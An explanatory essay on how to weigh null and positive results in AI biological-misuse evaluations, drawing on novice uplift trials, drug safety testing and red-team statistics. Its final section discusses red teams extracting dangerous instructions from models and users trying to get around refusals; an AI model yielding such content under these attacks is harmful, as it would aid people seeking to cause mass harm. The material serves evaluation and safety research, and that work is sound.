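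A trial's power is its sensitivity, and its significance threshold, here 5%, is its false-positive rate. The likelihood ratio of a non-significant result is therefore (1 − power) ÷ 0.95. At the planned 90% power, it would have been 0.11, strong evidence against the effect. At 73% power it is 0.28. At 36% it is only 0.67, so if an evaluator thought a rise to 12% was as likely as no effect, and knew only that the difference was not significant, they should lower the probability of that rise from 50% to 40%.

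### How likely were four successes?

The counts contain more information than the verdict. Suppose that the completion rate without models were known to be exactly 6.6%. If people with models complete the tasks at a rate p, the probability of exactly four successes among 77 people is:

1,353,275 × p⁴ × (1 − p)⁷³

The first number is how many different sets of four people could have succeeded. If the models have no effect, p is 6.6% and the probability of exactly four successes is 17.6%. If they raise the success rate by half, p is 9.9% and the probability is 6.5%. If they double it, p is 13.2% and the probability is 1.4%. The data would then favour no effect over a 1.5-fold effect by about 2.7 to 1, and over a twofold effect by about 13 to 1.

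But nobody knows the control rate that precisely. Five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 3% to 14%. If the true rate were 3.9% and the models doubled it to 7.8%, we would expect about three successes without models and six with them, and a result of five and four would not be surprising.

To allow for this, an evaluator can use, for each hypothesis, the control rate that best fits the results from both groups. The table shows how strongly the results then support no effect over effects of various sizes.

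| Effect of the models on completion | Odds in favour of no effect, control rate known to be 6.6% | Odds in favour of no effect, control rate unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2.7 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Twofold | 13 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |
| Threefold | 800 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| Fivefold | 50 million to 1 | 39 to 1 |

Averaging over all possible control rates, treated as equally likely beforehand, gives somewhat higher ratios of about 1.9 to 1 for the 1.5-fold effect and 3.9 to 1 for the twofold one. With either method, most of the apparent strength of the evidence came from treating the control rate as known. Using the figures in the last column, an evaluator who starts with even odds between no effect and a doubling should end with a 28% chance of a doubling, compared with 7% if the control rate is treated as known.

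The trial can still change a risk estimate substantially. Suppose an evaluator thinks that no effect, a 1.5-fold effect, a twofold effect and a fivefold effect are equally likely. The expected effect is then 2.4-fold. After the trial, the probability of no effect rises only from 25% to 48%, but the probability of a fivefold effect falls from 25% to about 1%, and the expected effect falls to 1.4-fold. If the added risk is proportional to the number of extra completions, it falls by about 70%. Small effects remain plausible, but the large ones, which contributed most of the expected harm, are now very unlikely.

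### The effect the trial was designed to find

If people with models had a 40.4% chance of completing the core tasks, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 would be less than one in 500 billion. The planned effect was a rise of 21.6 percentage points. Even assuming the control rate most favourable to a rise that large, the data are more than 100,000 times as likely if models had no effect. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 10 points worse with models to about 7 points better.

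Experts and professional forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. By the same calculation, the trial's result is evidence of about 850 to 1 against that 15-point rise. The result surprised most of the experts and forecasters, and several lowered their estimates of risk.

As a ratio, the planned effect (from 18.8% to 40.4%) is a 2.15-fold increase. That ratio is inside the trial's interval, and the data count against it by only about 3 to 1. So the trial ruled out a large rise in the share of novices who succeed, but not a doubling of a small share.

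Whether the absolute difference or the ratio matters depends on how the risk is estimated. Someone who feared that models would make a large fraction of amateurs competent has good reason to be less worried. But someone who multiplies a small baseline risk by the uplift needs the ratio, and the result doesn't rule out a doubling.

### Signs of a smaller effect

Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, points out in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that so few people finished the core sequence that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. More people completed the individual tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059).

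Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, the difference in the cell task was significant (80% compared with 63%). This is weaker evidence than it looks because Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately without adjusting for multiple comparisons. If the models had no effect, four independent tests would still have about a 19% chance of producing at least one significant result.

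After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participant skill. They estimated a 1.42-fold increase in success on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Given the model and its priors, there is a 95% chance that the true effect lies in that interval and an 85.5% chance that AI helped at least a little. The interval's upper end matches that of the main result only by coincidence.

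The combined estimate uses more of the data than the main result, but the researchers chose this analysis after they knew few people had finished. It also applies to a typical task, whereas someone making a virus has to complete every core task. For the core sequence, the same model gives an estimate of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. If the steps were independent, chance would produce a lead that consistent about once in 180,000 trials. But they aren't independent, because a person who starts well is counted again at each later step. When Hong and colleagues analysed how far each person got, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. These figures are consistent with the main result, because its interval includes a 1.4-fold effect, which a trial of this size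 would usually have failed to detect.

### How much of the failure was due to bad advice?

A trial that finds no significant difference does not show why the models helped so little. We can expect newer models to help more only to the extent that participants were held back by bad advice rather than a lack of hands-on practice.

In one of the tasks, participants had to choose the right materials and method before doing any laboratory work. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials asked for the right ones. Only 12 went on to complete the task, so lack of hands-on skill seemed to be the main obstacle.

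Rodriguez and colleagues, of SecureBio and RAND, checked this against the participants' notebooks in November 2026. Many people had asked for several materials, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination and four used a wrong method. Of the 29 people left who could have succeeded, 12 did, so the success rate at the practical stage was 41%, not the 21% the original coding implied.

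With only 29 people, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 26% to 59%. The people who chose correctly may also have been more capable than the rest, which is why Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the rate could be as high as 41%. The internet group had no AI advice to mislead it but did about equally well on the task as a whole (18%, compared with 16%), so it evidently had other difficulties.

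On the generous assumption that all 60 people had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. If completions of the whole core sequence had also doubled, about eight of the 77 people with models would have completed it, compared with five of the 76 without, and the difference would still not have been significant.

The reanalysis doesn't change the estimate for the models of summer 2025, because their bad advice was part of their effect and a real novice would have received it too. But it weakens the inference from those models to later ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most and handle badly written prompts better.

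As a rough estimate, suppose there is an even chance that a 2026 model has the same effect as the 2025 models, because the same obstacles still hold novices back, and an even chance that the old trial tells us nothing about the newer model. The evidence against a doubling then weakens from 2.6:1 to about 1.6:1. Starting from even odds, the probability that the newer model doubles the completion rate is 39%, compared with 28% for the models in the trial.

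Rodriguez and colleagues tested only the advice, though, and better advice doesn't guarantee more success in the laboratory. In Hong and colleagues' trial, four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to look at, although photographs can be useful when an experiment goes wrong. But people who uploaded more images or used the models more heavily did no better at the cell task, so it isn't clear that more practice with AI would have changed much. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote in an essay for METR (2026) that a trial like this measures a model's ability together with people's ability to use it. Hong and colleagues advise against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

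### Why novices gained so much more at a computer

At about the same time, researchers from SecureBio and Scale AI reported a large and clearly significant effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* covers eight sets of biology problems that people worked on at a computer for up to 13 hours. Its main result is that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

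Strictly, 4.16 is an odds ratio. Applied to the internet group's 5% accuracy, it gives about 18%, a roughly 3.6-fold increase. The ends of the interval correspond to about 12% and 27%, so even the lower end is a large gain.

The interval accounts for chance variation but not for how participants differed from ordinary novices. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people, with technical backgrounds, did the programming tasks, usually one task each. Some participants in both groups had experience testing language models, which an ordinary novice wouldn't have. The result is therefore strong evidence that models helped these people, but weaker evidence of how much they help novices in general.

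The two studies don't conflict, because they measured different parts of the work. Suppose a laboratory task requires the right plan and the manual skill to carry it out. Half of the people with only the internet find the right plan, and 12% of those who have it carry it out successfully, so 6% complete the task. If a model raises the share with the right plan to 80%, completion rises to 9.6%, a 1.6-fold increase that would probably not be statistically significant in a trial with 153 people. Even if everyone had the right plan, the rate would only double, to 12%. The computer-based study left much more room for improvement, because people without models got about 95% of its questions wrong.

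The exception in the computer-based study fits this explanation. On a long virology design task, people with models scored 53% and people without them scored 58%. The researchers had given everyone the paper that described the method, and they suspect this removed most of what a model could have added.

The novices also didn't get the full benefit of the models. On most of the tests where the researchers could compare the two, the best model working alone outscored novices using models. On a molecular biology test, for example, the model scored 49% and the novices 25%. An attacker could copy a model's answers to a written exam, but somebody still has to do the work in a laboratory, so there is less reason to expect a person using the model there to do as well as its own score suggests.

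The computer-based study is evidence that models supply knowledge, while the laboratory trial helps show whether that knowledge was enough for novices to finish the practical work. An evaluator who relied only on the computer-based study would have overestimated how many novices could do so in 2025.

### The planning studies of 2024

The null results of two earlier studies were easier to misread. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise in which teams planned a biological attack, some with language models and some with only the internet. Experts scored the plans, none of which was viable. A forum post about the study, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*, lists 12 teams in the main comparison and quotes the finding that the two kinds of plan were "statistically indistinguishable".

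RAND concluded in its abstract that the models "did not measurably change the risk" of such an attack. But with only 12 teams, the study could have missed a large change. Even if the teams had been split six against six, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was at least about 1.8 standard deviations, which would put the average team with AI above roughly 96% of the teams without it.

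OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, access to the model raised the experts' average score by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. The company reported that neither gain was statistically significant and described the uplift as "at most" mild. But it also acknowledged that with 100 people the study could detect only very large effects, so the result can't establish that the uplift is at most mild.

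Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected to the significance test. OpenAI had used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, so ten comparisons would lower it from 5% to 0.5%. The correction protects against researchers who test many things and report whichever result is significant. Marcus argued that OpenAI had only one main question, whether the model made people more accurate, and that a simple test of that question would have given a significant result.

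This criticism of the correction is sound, especially for a safety test, where missing a real effect may be worse than raising a false alarm. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend reporting both corrected and uncorrected p-values for the same reason.

Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He notes that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compares this to five coin tosses all landing tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same experts did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 group happened to contain better biologists, it would tend to lead on all of them. He also notes that on one task, four of the 25 experts with the model reached the level of concern, compared with one of the 25 without it. If the model made no difference, a split at least that favourable to it would occur by chance about 17% of the time, and this was the most striking result among several tasks.

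Both studies were also limited in scope. RAND examined only the planning of an attack and OpenAI only access to information, which is why Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought their conclusions may have been overstated. For the same reason, a significant gain in planning would not have shown that anyone could build a weapon.

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) nevertheless used both null results as evidence that access to information through the models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack. They also gave other reasons, including how much work remains once an attacker has the information. But combining null results from small studies adds only modest evidence. If each study had 30% power to detect an effect that mattered, each null result would have a likelihood ratio of 0.74, and the two together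 would cut the odds of that effect by only about half.

### What would make a null result reassuring

Vaccaro and colleagues propose that researchers first decide on the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, then recruit enough people to have 95% power to detect it. If the difference is not significant, they should run an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out every effect larger than that limit. Ruling out those effects provides evidence of safety, which a nonsignificant difference alone does not.

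They give a fivefold improvement as an example of such a limit. By that standard, the trial by Hong and colleagues was large enough and its result is reassuring, because the interval ends at 2.62. The same result would not be reassuring if the limit were a doubling. Researchers therefore need to set the limit before they see the data and explain why smaller effects would be tolerable. A fivefold limit is hard to defend if the baseline risk is already serious, because a model that tripled that risk would count as safe.

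Ruling out smaller effects requires much larger trials. With a control rate of 6.6% and the trial's one-sided test, 90% power to detect a doubling would take about 350 people in each group, and a 1.5-fold effect would take about 1,200. Longer trials or easier tasks would reduce these numbers because more people would finish, but easier tasks would be less realistic.

Finding people who can run an uplift trial may be harder than finding the money. The 2025 trial took a team of four over a year. It cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million that Righetti gives for LAB-Bench, a set of written biology questions. Most of the trial's cost was fixed, and once the participants are in place, it is easy to let them use another model.

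Righetti recommended in February 2026 that trials like this be run about every six months. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues still described a laboratory trial of more advanced models as future work. The best evidence on what novices can do in a laboratory with AI therefore still comes from models that their developers have replaced several times.

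## What has drug safety testing learned about negative findings?

Drug regulators have had to act on negative findings for far longer than AI developers have. Before a company tries a new drug on people, regulators around the world require tests on at least two species, usually a rodent and a non-rodent. Like the proxy tasks used in place of real misuse, animal tests are a safer substitute for observing harm in people, and the decision to go ahead usually depends on a negative result.

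Toxicologists can also compare animal test results for thousands of drugs with the effects of the same drugs in people, so they can calculate likelihood ratios that AI evaluators have to guess.

### The dispute over animal tests

In *An Analysis of the Use of Animal Models in Predicting Human Toxicology*, Bailey, Thew and Balls (2014) calculated likelihood ratios from data on 2,366 drugs. For each kind of side effect, they counted the drugs that caused it in animals, in people, in both or in neither. Toxicologists usually invert the likelihood ratio of a negative result, so that a larger number is more reassuring. An inverse ratio of 2 means a negative result is twice as likely for a drug that is safe in people as for one that is harmful.

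The table gives the median ratio for each species. The last column shows how a negative result changes the probability that a drug is safe, if that probability starts at 70%.

| Species | Likelihood ratio of a positive result (range) | Inverse ratio of a negative result | Chance of safety after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 28 (5 to 549) | 1.10 | 72% |
| Rabbit | 101 (13 to 1,348) | 1.12 | 72% |
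| Mouse | 203 (23 to 2,361) | 1.39 | 76% |
| Rat | 253 (24 to 2,360) | 1.82 | 81% |

*Recent efforts to elucidate the scientific validity of animal-based drug tests* (Bailey and Balls, 2019) adds that a negative result raises the 70% to only 70.4% in monkeys, and to 74% on average across all five species. Positive results carry much more weight, but that weight varies about a hundredfold within each species. Some of the variation is probably noise, because the highest values tended to come from side effects that few drugs had caused.

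A positive result in dogs is much stronger evidence than a negative one, just as heavy smoking is stronger evidence for airway disease than its absence is against it. If a side effect had both of the median likelihood ratios for dogs, dogs would show it for about 9% of the drugs that cause it in people and about 0.3% of the drugs that don't.

Drug-company scientists Monticello, Jones and colleagues (2017) came to the opposite conclusion in *Current nonclinical testing paradigm enables safe entry to First-In-Human clinical trials*, which compared animal results for 182 drugs with the drugs' first trials in people. When the animals showed no harm to an organ system, the people also showed none 86% of the time. The scientists concluded that a lack of toxicity in animals "strongly predicts a similar outcome in the clinic".

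The two sets of figures are easier to reconcile than the two conclusions. In the company data, the animal tests came back negative for 84% of the cases that proved safe in people and 52% of the cases that proved harmful. Dividing the first by the second gives an inverse ratio of about 1.6, which is how much a negative result multiplies the odds of safety. An 86% chance of safety after a negative result is odds of about 6.1 to 1, so the odds before the test must have been about 3.8 to 1, or 79%. The negative result therefore raised the chance of safety from 79% to 86%, and most of the reassurance came from the high chance of safety before the test.

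Monticello and colleagues partly acknowledged this in a passage that Bailey and Balls quote. They attributed the high figure largely to how rarely the drugs harmed people, since companies had already screened the drugs by computer, in the laboratory and in some earlier animal work.

If a drug has a 70% chance of being safe, the companies' ratio would raise that chance to 79% and the critics' ratio would raise it to 74%, so the two sides disagree by about five percentage points. A test that cuts the chance of harm from 21% to 14% is far from strong evidence of safety, but it can still be worth running before volunteers take a drug.

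AI developers could easily make a similar mistake with predictive values. If 99 models in 100 add no risk of a certain kind, a worthless test that gives every model a negative result will be right 99% of the time. A record of correct negative results is evidence that the test works only if harmful models would have been less likely to test negative.

Both sides had an interest in their conclusions. Bailey and Thew worked for the British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection, which helped pay for the 2014 study, and Balls was linked to a charity that promotes alternatives to animal experiments. Monticello and colleagues worked for companies such as Eli Lilly, Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, which run these tests. *Animal to human translation* (Leenaars, Kouwenaar and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 121 publications and found reported success rates from 0% to 100%, with a high risk of bias.

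### What the largest study found

The newest large study, *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans* (Liu and Fan, 2026), examined 7,565 drugs, including some that never reached the market. When Liu and Fan grouped side effects by organ system, most inverse ratios for negative results were close to 1. An inverse ratio of 3 would be useful, since it would raise a 70% chance of safety to 88%, but only a few individual side effects had a higher ratio than that. Liu and Fan are Johnson & Johnson employees, so industry scientists have now confirmed the critics' main finding about negative results.

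A positive result in animals was much stronger evidence when researchers defined the harm precisely. "Immune-mediated hepatitis" in animals had a likelihood ratio of 322 for the same condition in people, while "hepatotoxicity", a general term for liver damage, had a ratio of 2.2. Broad labels combine injuries with different causes, so a match between species means less. An AI evaluation that reports "biological risk" as a single category may have the same problem.

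Rats can't vomit, so a lack of vomiting in rats is no evidence that a drug won't make people vomit. But stomach inflammation in rats predicts vomiting in people well, with a likelihood ratio of about 30 for conventional small-molecule drugs. A proxy can therefore be good without resembling the harm, as long as the two share a cause.

Liu and Fan had to estimate how many drugs truly lacked each side effect, because researchers don't look for every effect of every drug. If nobody examined the animals' eyes, the database won't list eye damage. These gaps make animal tests seem less sensitive than they are when researchers search properly.

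### The drugs that never reached people

All of these studies leave out the drugs that companies abandoned after bad animal results. *Six decades of evidence* (Filipova, Fox and colleagues, September 2026), a letter from critics of animal testing, accepts that this is a limitation of the whole literature, since nobody knows what those drugs would have done to people.

A useful animal test can look nearly useless if a study leaves out the drugs that companies abandoned after positive results. Suppose that 100 of 200 drugs are harmful to people, and that the test gives a positive result for 60 of the harmful drugs and 10 of the safe ones. A negative result is then 2.25 times as probable for a safe drug as for a harmful one (90% compared with 40%). Now suppose companies abandon four-fifths of the drugs with positive results. Of the drugs that reach people, 52 are harmful and 92 are safe, and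 40 of the harmful drugs and 90 of the safe ones had negative results. A researcher who studies only these drugs will calculate a ratio of 1.27 instead of 2.25.

The share of negative results that were correct is the same in both cases, 90 out of 130, or 69%, because companies abandoned only drugs with positive results. Bailey and Balls prefer likelihood ratios to predictive values because the ratios don't depend on how common harm is, which is a good reason to use them when applying results from one group of drugs to another. But predictive values are less distorted when many positive results are missing from the data, so animal tests may be more useful than either side's ratios suggest.

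AI evaluators will face this problem if they ever collect enough cases to measure how well their tests predict harm. A developer that withholds or repairs a model after a positive result removes that model from any later comparison between test results and harm.

Predictive values also differ between groups of patients. *Pre-clinical animal models are poor predictors of human toxicities* (Atkins, George and colleagues, 2020) covers first trials of 108 cancer drugs and reports that a median of only 50% of negative animal results were right. Cancer drugs are often toxic, so part of the gap between 50% and 86% arises because they are less likely to be safe before any test is run.

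The rest appears to reflect weaker tests. Dividing the odds of harm after a positive result by the odds after a negative one gives a ratio that doesn't depend on the prior. A worthless test would have a ratio of 1. The ratio is 4.6 in the data from Monticello and colleagues and about 1.9 in the cancer figures. The comparison is rough because the cancer figures are medians over many kinds of harm.

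Bailey and Balls also point out that more than 90% of drugs that seemed safe and effective in animals failed in human trials. That figure is poor evidence about safety tests, because drugs fail for many reasons. Filipova and colleagues cite a study of failed drugs that attributed 57% of failures to lack of efficacy and 17% to safety problems.

### Proving that the study could have found something

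Drug regulators have developed several ways to make negative findings more trustworthy, and one of the clearest comes from studies of heart rhythm. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, the part of a heartbeat trace that covers the heart muscle's contraction and recovery, which can lead to a dangerous irregular rhythm. This irregular rhythm is usually too rare to appear in a small trial, so researchers measure the QT interval instead.

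The international guideline, published in the United States as FDA's *E14 Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005), recommends testing a positive control, a drug known to lengthen the QT interval, alongside the new drug and a placebo. If the study doesn't detect the control's known effect, its failure to detect one from the new drug isn't reassuring.

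The control's effect also has to be the right size. In its answers to companies' questions, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says that a study must be able to detect a lengthening of about 5 milliseconds, the level at which regulators become concerned. A control with a very large effect doesn't establish this, because a study could detect that effect and still miss one of 5 milliseconds. The control's effect should also be close to its usual size, since an unusually small one suggests that the study is underestimating effects.

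AI evaluators who build positive controls could copy this. A test that detects a model far above the danger level may miss one that has just reached it, so the most informative control is a model whose ability is close to the level at which the developer would act.

In June 2026 the FDA set out when companies can leave out a separate control. One way to qualify is to test the drug at blood levels well above those patients are likely to reach, commonly twice the level expected in the worst realistic case, such as a patient who has a failing organ or takes another medicine that slows the drug's removal. If the drug has no effect even at the higher level, an effect at normal levels is unlikely.

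An AI evaluator can do something similar by giving the model more computing time than an attacker could afford. But extra time may not make up for a poor harness or a scoring error, so evaluators still need a positive control to catch those.

### Ruling out the largest tolerable harm

A heart-rhythm study also has to rule out an effect of a stated size. According to *Should you run a dedicated TQT study*, the upper end of the one-sided 95% confidence interval must be below 10 milliseconds at the time of the drug's largest effect. If the best estimate is 3 milliseconds and the standard error is 3, the upper limit is about 8, and the drug meets the requirement. If the standard error is 5, perhaps because the study was smaller, the upper limit is about 11 and the drug doesn't meet it, so a company no longer benefits from running a study too small to detect an effect.

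The FDA applied the same idea to diabetes drugs in December 2008, after an analysis linked one of them, rosiglitazone, to heart attacks. A company seeking approval for a new type 2 diabetes drug had to show that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk of serious heart and circulatory events was below 1.8. If the upper end fell between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3.

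Meeting the stricter limit takes much more evidence. If the drug makes no difference, a trial needs about 122 heart attacks, strokes and similar events to have a 90% chance of ruling out a ratio of 1.8, but about 611 to rule out 1.3. If 2% of patients have such an event each year, the trial needs about 6,100 patient-years of follow-up to rule out 1.8 and about 30,500 to rule out 1.3.

With 122 events, the observed ratio has to be below about 1.26 for the upper limit to fall below 1.8, so a limit of 1.8 didn't mean that the FDA would accept an 80% increase in risk. The two stages let patients have a promising drug while the company collected the remaining evidence.

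The interval in the laboratory uplift trial by Hong and colleagues extended up to 2.62, so the trial would have met neither limit. The right limits for uplift may be different, but a developer could use the same two stages, with a looser limit for release to a restricted group and a tighter one for general release.

In 2020 the FDA proposed to stop requiring companies to rule out the same increase in the risk of heart attacks and strokes for every new diabetes drug. By then, the large trials had found no such increase, and some of the drugs had reduced the risk. The FDA proposed instead that companies test each drug on enough people for long enough, including older patients and patients with heart or kidney disease. It could relax the rule because a decade of trials had lowered the prior probability that a new drug would cause this harm. The trials had also found that one drug, saxagliptin,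 increased hospital admissions for heart failure, which the rule didn't cover.

### Why "no observed effect" rewards small studies

Toxicologists have traditionally looked for the highest dose at which a study finds no harmful effect. FDA's *M3(R2) Nonclinical Safety Studies for the Conduct of Human Clinical Trials* calls this the "No Observed Adverse Effect Level". Regulators then divide it by a safety factor to allow for differences between animals and people. Liu and Fan say this factor is 10 by default when setting a first human dose.

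A finding of "no observed effect" depends on how many animals the study uses. If a dose harms 10% of animals, a study with five animals at that dose has a 59% chance of showing no harm, while a study with 50 has only a 0.5% chance. A company that saves money by testing fewer animals is therefore more likely to find no observed effect at a harmful dose, and may be allowed a higher dose as a result.

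The benchmark dose removes this reward. Researchers choose a level of harm in advance, such as an extra 10% of animals affected. They fit a curve to the results from all the doses, estimate the dose that causes that much harm, and use the lower end of the confidence interval as the starting point for a safety limit. A large study might estimate the dose at 20 milligrams, with the lower end of the interval at 15. A small study with the same estimate might have a lower end of 6, so the company would have to accept a lower dose or collect more data. The European Food Safety Authority has regarded the benchmark dose as the more scientifically advanced method since 2009.

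The result of a safety test depends on which subjects researchers test. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Assessing Safety and Toxicology* (2018), the geneticist Alison Harrill described studies of the toxic chemical benzene. The benchmark concentration was 7.2 parts per million in a study of 44 people, but 0.205 parts per million in mice bred to be genetically diverse. The mouse figure is 35 times lower and would lead to a much stricter limit. Laboratory animals are usually young, healthy and genetically similar, so studies that use only them can miss harm to more vulnerable people.

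In an AI evaluation, the closest equivalent of a dose is the computing time or number of attempts the model gets. A report that a model never succeeded with up to 10 million tokens is like a no-effect level in that testing fewer tasks with fewer attempts makes the result easier to obtain. An evaluator could instead measure success at several budgets, estimate the budget at which the model would succeed 10% of the time, and report the lower confidence limit on that budget.

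This works only if success rises fairly smoothly with budget. On a long simulated attack, a model may fail completely until its budget is large enough to reach the end. In that case, the evaluator needs to measure partial progress, such as the number of steps completed, to have a curve to fit.

### Looking for harm after approval

Drug regulators don't assume that testing before approval has found every harm. If no patient in a trial of 3,000 has a certain reaction, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, by the rule of three. A reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 would probably not appear in a trial that size, but it would harm about 100 people if a million took the drug.

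Filipova and colleagues cite a study in which animal tests had identified only 19% of the serious reactions that appeared after drugs went on sale. This figure understates how much animal tests detect overall, because it leaves out the reactions that earlier testing prevented. It is still a good reason to keep looking for serious reactions when animal tests find none.

Even a careful first trial can miss long-term harms. Brian Berridge of GlaxoSmithKline told the workshop about a trial of bardoxolone methyl, a drug for patients with diabetes and advanced kidney disease. Researchers stopped the trial because patients taking the drug had more heart problems, but by then they had been taking it for an average of seven months. Berridge thought that animal tests protect most volunteers in early trials well but aren't designed to find rare reactions in unusually susceptible patients.

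Surveillance after approval can produce misleading negative findings too. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) explains that random errors in recording who was harmed usually make a drug's effect look smaller. If a drug doubles the rate of liver damage from 1% to 2%, but doctors wrongly record liver damage in 5% of unaffected patients, the recorded rates are 5.95% without the drug and 6.9% with it. The doubling then looks like a 16% increase.

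Other errors can make a drug look worse than it is. Doctors tend to give certain painkillers to patients who are already at risk of stomach bleeding, so those patients may bleed more often even if the drug isn't the cause. Doctors may also find more side effects in patients they examine more closely. Hammad and colleagues work in the drug industry, but these errors are well known to epidemiologists and can also make a drug look safer than it is.

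Developers of closed AI models can carry out surveillance by monitoring requests and investigating suspicious accounts. But someone planning an attack will try to hide it, whereas most patients with side effects want a doctor to know. Developers also can't wait for a confirmed case if the harm would be an epidemic, so they have to look for earlier signs, such as repeated attempts to get around refusals.

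### How far the comparison holds

The most important difference between drug testing and AI evaluation is the number of past cases. Liu and Fan could calculate likelihood ratios because thousands of drugs had both animal and human results. There is no comparable set of AI models that were tested for a catastrophic capability and then followed to see whether the catastrophe happened. Evaluators can measure how often a test detects a known capability, but they still have to use judgement to estimate how likely that capability is to lead to harm.

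A drug also keeps the same molecular structure, so evidence about it accumulates over the years. A test result for an AI model goes out of date much sooner. The second stage of the diabetes rule could take years, and by then an AI model might have few users left.

Drug developers expose people to new drugs gradually. The first trials typically involve 6 to 12 people, small doses and close monitoring, according to Bailey and Balls, and larger trials follow only if those go well. The FDA acknowledges that some compounds that seemed safe in animals have killed people in trials, but staged exposure means that a false negative usually harms a few volunteers before it can harm a million patients. Some AI developers now restrict their first releases, though a single user with a sufficiently dangerous model could cause harm far beyond the group that has access.

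The side effects in these studies were also accidental. A reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 remains rare because patients don't look for the dose or combination that will cause it. Attackers search for a model's rare failures, and they can repeat and share any method that works. A failure rate measured in ordinary use can therefore badly underestimate the risk from people who intend harm.

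AI evaluators have some advantages over toxicologists. They can test the actual model instead of a different species, repeat a test thousands of times, and remove the safeguards without injuring a volunteer. They can also test the model again whenever its tools change. A negative result in an AI evaluation can therefore be much stronger evidence about capability than a negative result in dogs is about side effects in humans, provided the evaluators measure how often their test misses a capability the model has.

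## What does one red-team success show, and what needs a measured success rate?

A single red-team success that other testers can reproduce establishes that a model can be made to do something harmful. Showing whether it will do so often, with little effort or for ordinary users requires a measured success rate. Similarly, one well-documented case of liver failure with no other explanation can show that a drug is able to cause it, but regulators need data on many patients to estimate how often it does.

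### How likely is a false finding?

Suppose a red team reports that it got dangerous instructions from a model. Kaur simplifies the likelihood ratio of this finding to 1 ÷ ε, where ε is the chance of getting such a report about a model that can't produce the instructions. If ε is 1%, the ratio is 100, and an evaluator who thought there was a 10% chance that the model could produce them should raise that to 92%.

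The simplification assumes that the testers would almost certainly succeed with a capable model. If they would succeed only 30% of the time, the ratio falls to about 31 and the evaluator's final probability is 77%.

The chance of a false finding, ε, applies to the whole campaign, so it can be much higher than the chance that a grader misjudges one answer. Suppose an automated grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. In a run of 520 harmless answers, it would flag at least one 99.5% of the time, so a report of a flagged answer is almost no evidence. If a specialist then reads the flagged answers and wrongly confirms one in 50, ε falls to about 10%. A second specialist who makes independent mistakes at the same rate would lower it to about 0.2%, and the ratio would rise to nearly 500.

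Some outputs only look harmful. A model can invent a procedure that sounds expert but wouldn't work, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that invented answers can fool commonly used automated graders. Sometimes the request itself is harmless. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for two OpenAI models on ten requests meant to seek help with political activities that the company prohibited. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that answering only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed.

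Testers can also do the hard part themselves. A virologist who corrects a model's mistakes and steers it towards the right method may end up with a sound protocol that no beginner could have obtained. The genuine transcript is evidence of what the virologist and the model can do together. Repeating the exercise with the same virologist will probably reproduce the error. A repeat lowers ε only if it removes the likely source of the mistake, for example by using a tester without the specialist's training.

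### One harmful output among many

For claims about rates, a single harmful output can be surprisingly weak evidence. In the comparison that Kaur uses for runs with no harmful outputs, p is an elevated rate and r is the acceptable rate as a fraction of it. The likelihood ratio of exactly one harmful output in n independent trials is:

**(1 ÷ r) × [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − rp)]^(n − 1)**

The table uses 520 prompts and an acceptable rate that is half the elevated rate. The last two columns assume that the evaluator initially gives the elevated rate a 50% probability.

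| Elevated rate | Likelihood ratio, no harmful outputs | Likelihood ratio, one harmful output | Probability of elevated rate after none | Probability of elevated rate after one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 7% | 13% |
| 1 in 200 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 21% | 35% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 | 44% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 1.95 | 49% | 66% |

In the top row, finding one harmful output in 520 trials makes the elevated rate less likely. A model with the elevated rate of 1 in 100 should produce about five harmful outputs in that many trials, and a model with half that rate should produce two or three. One is fewer than either number, but closer to what the safer model would produce.

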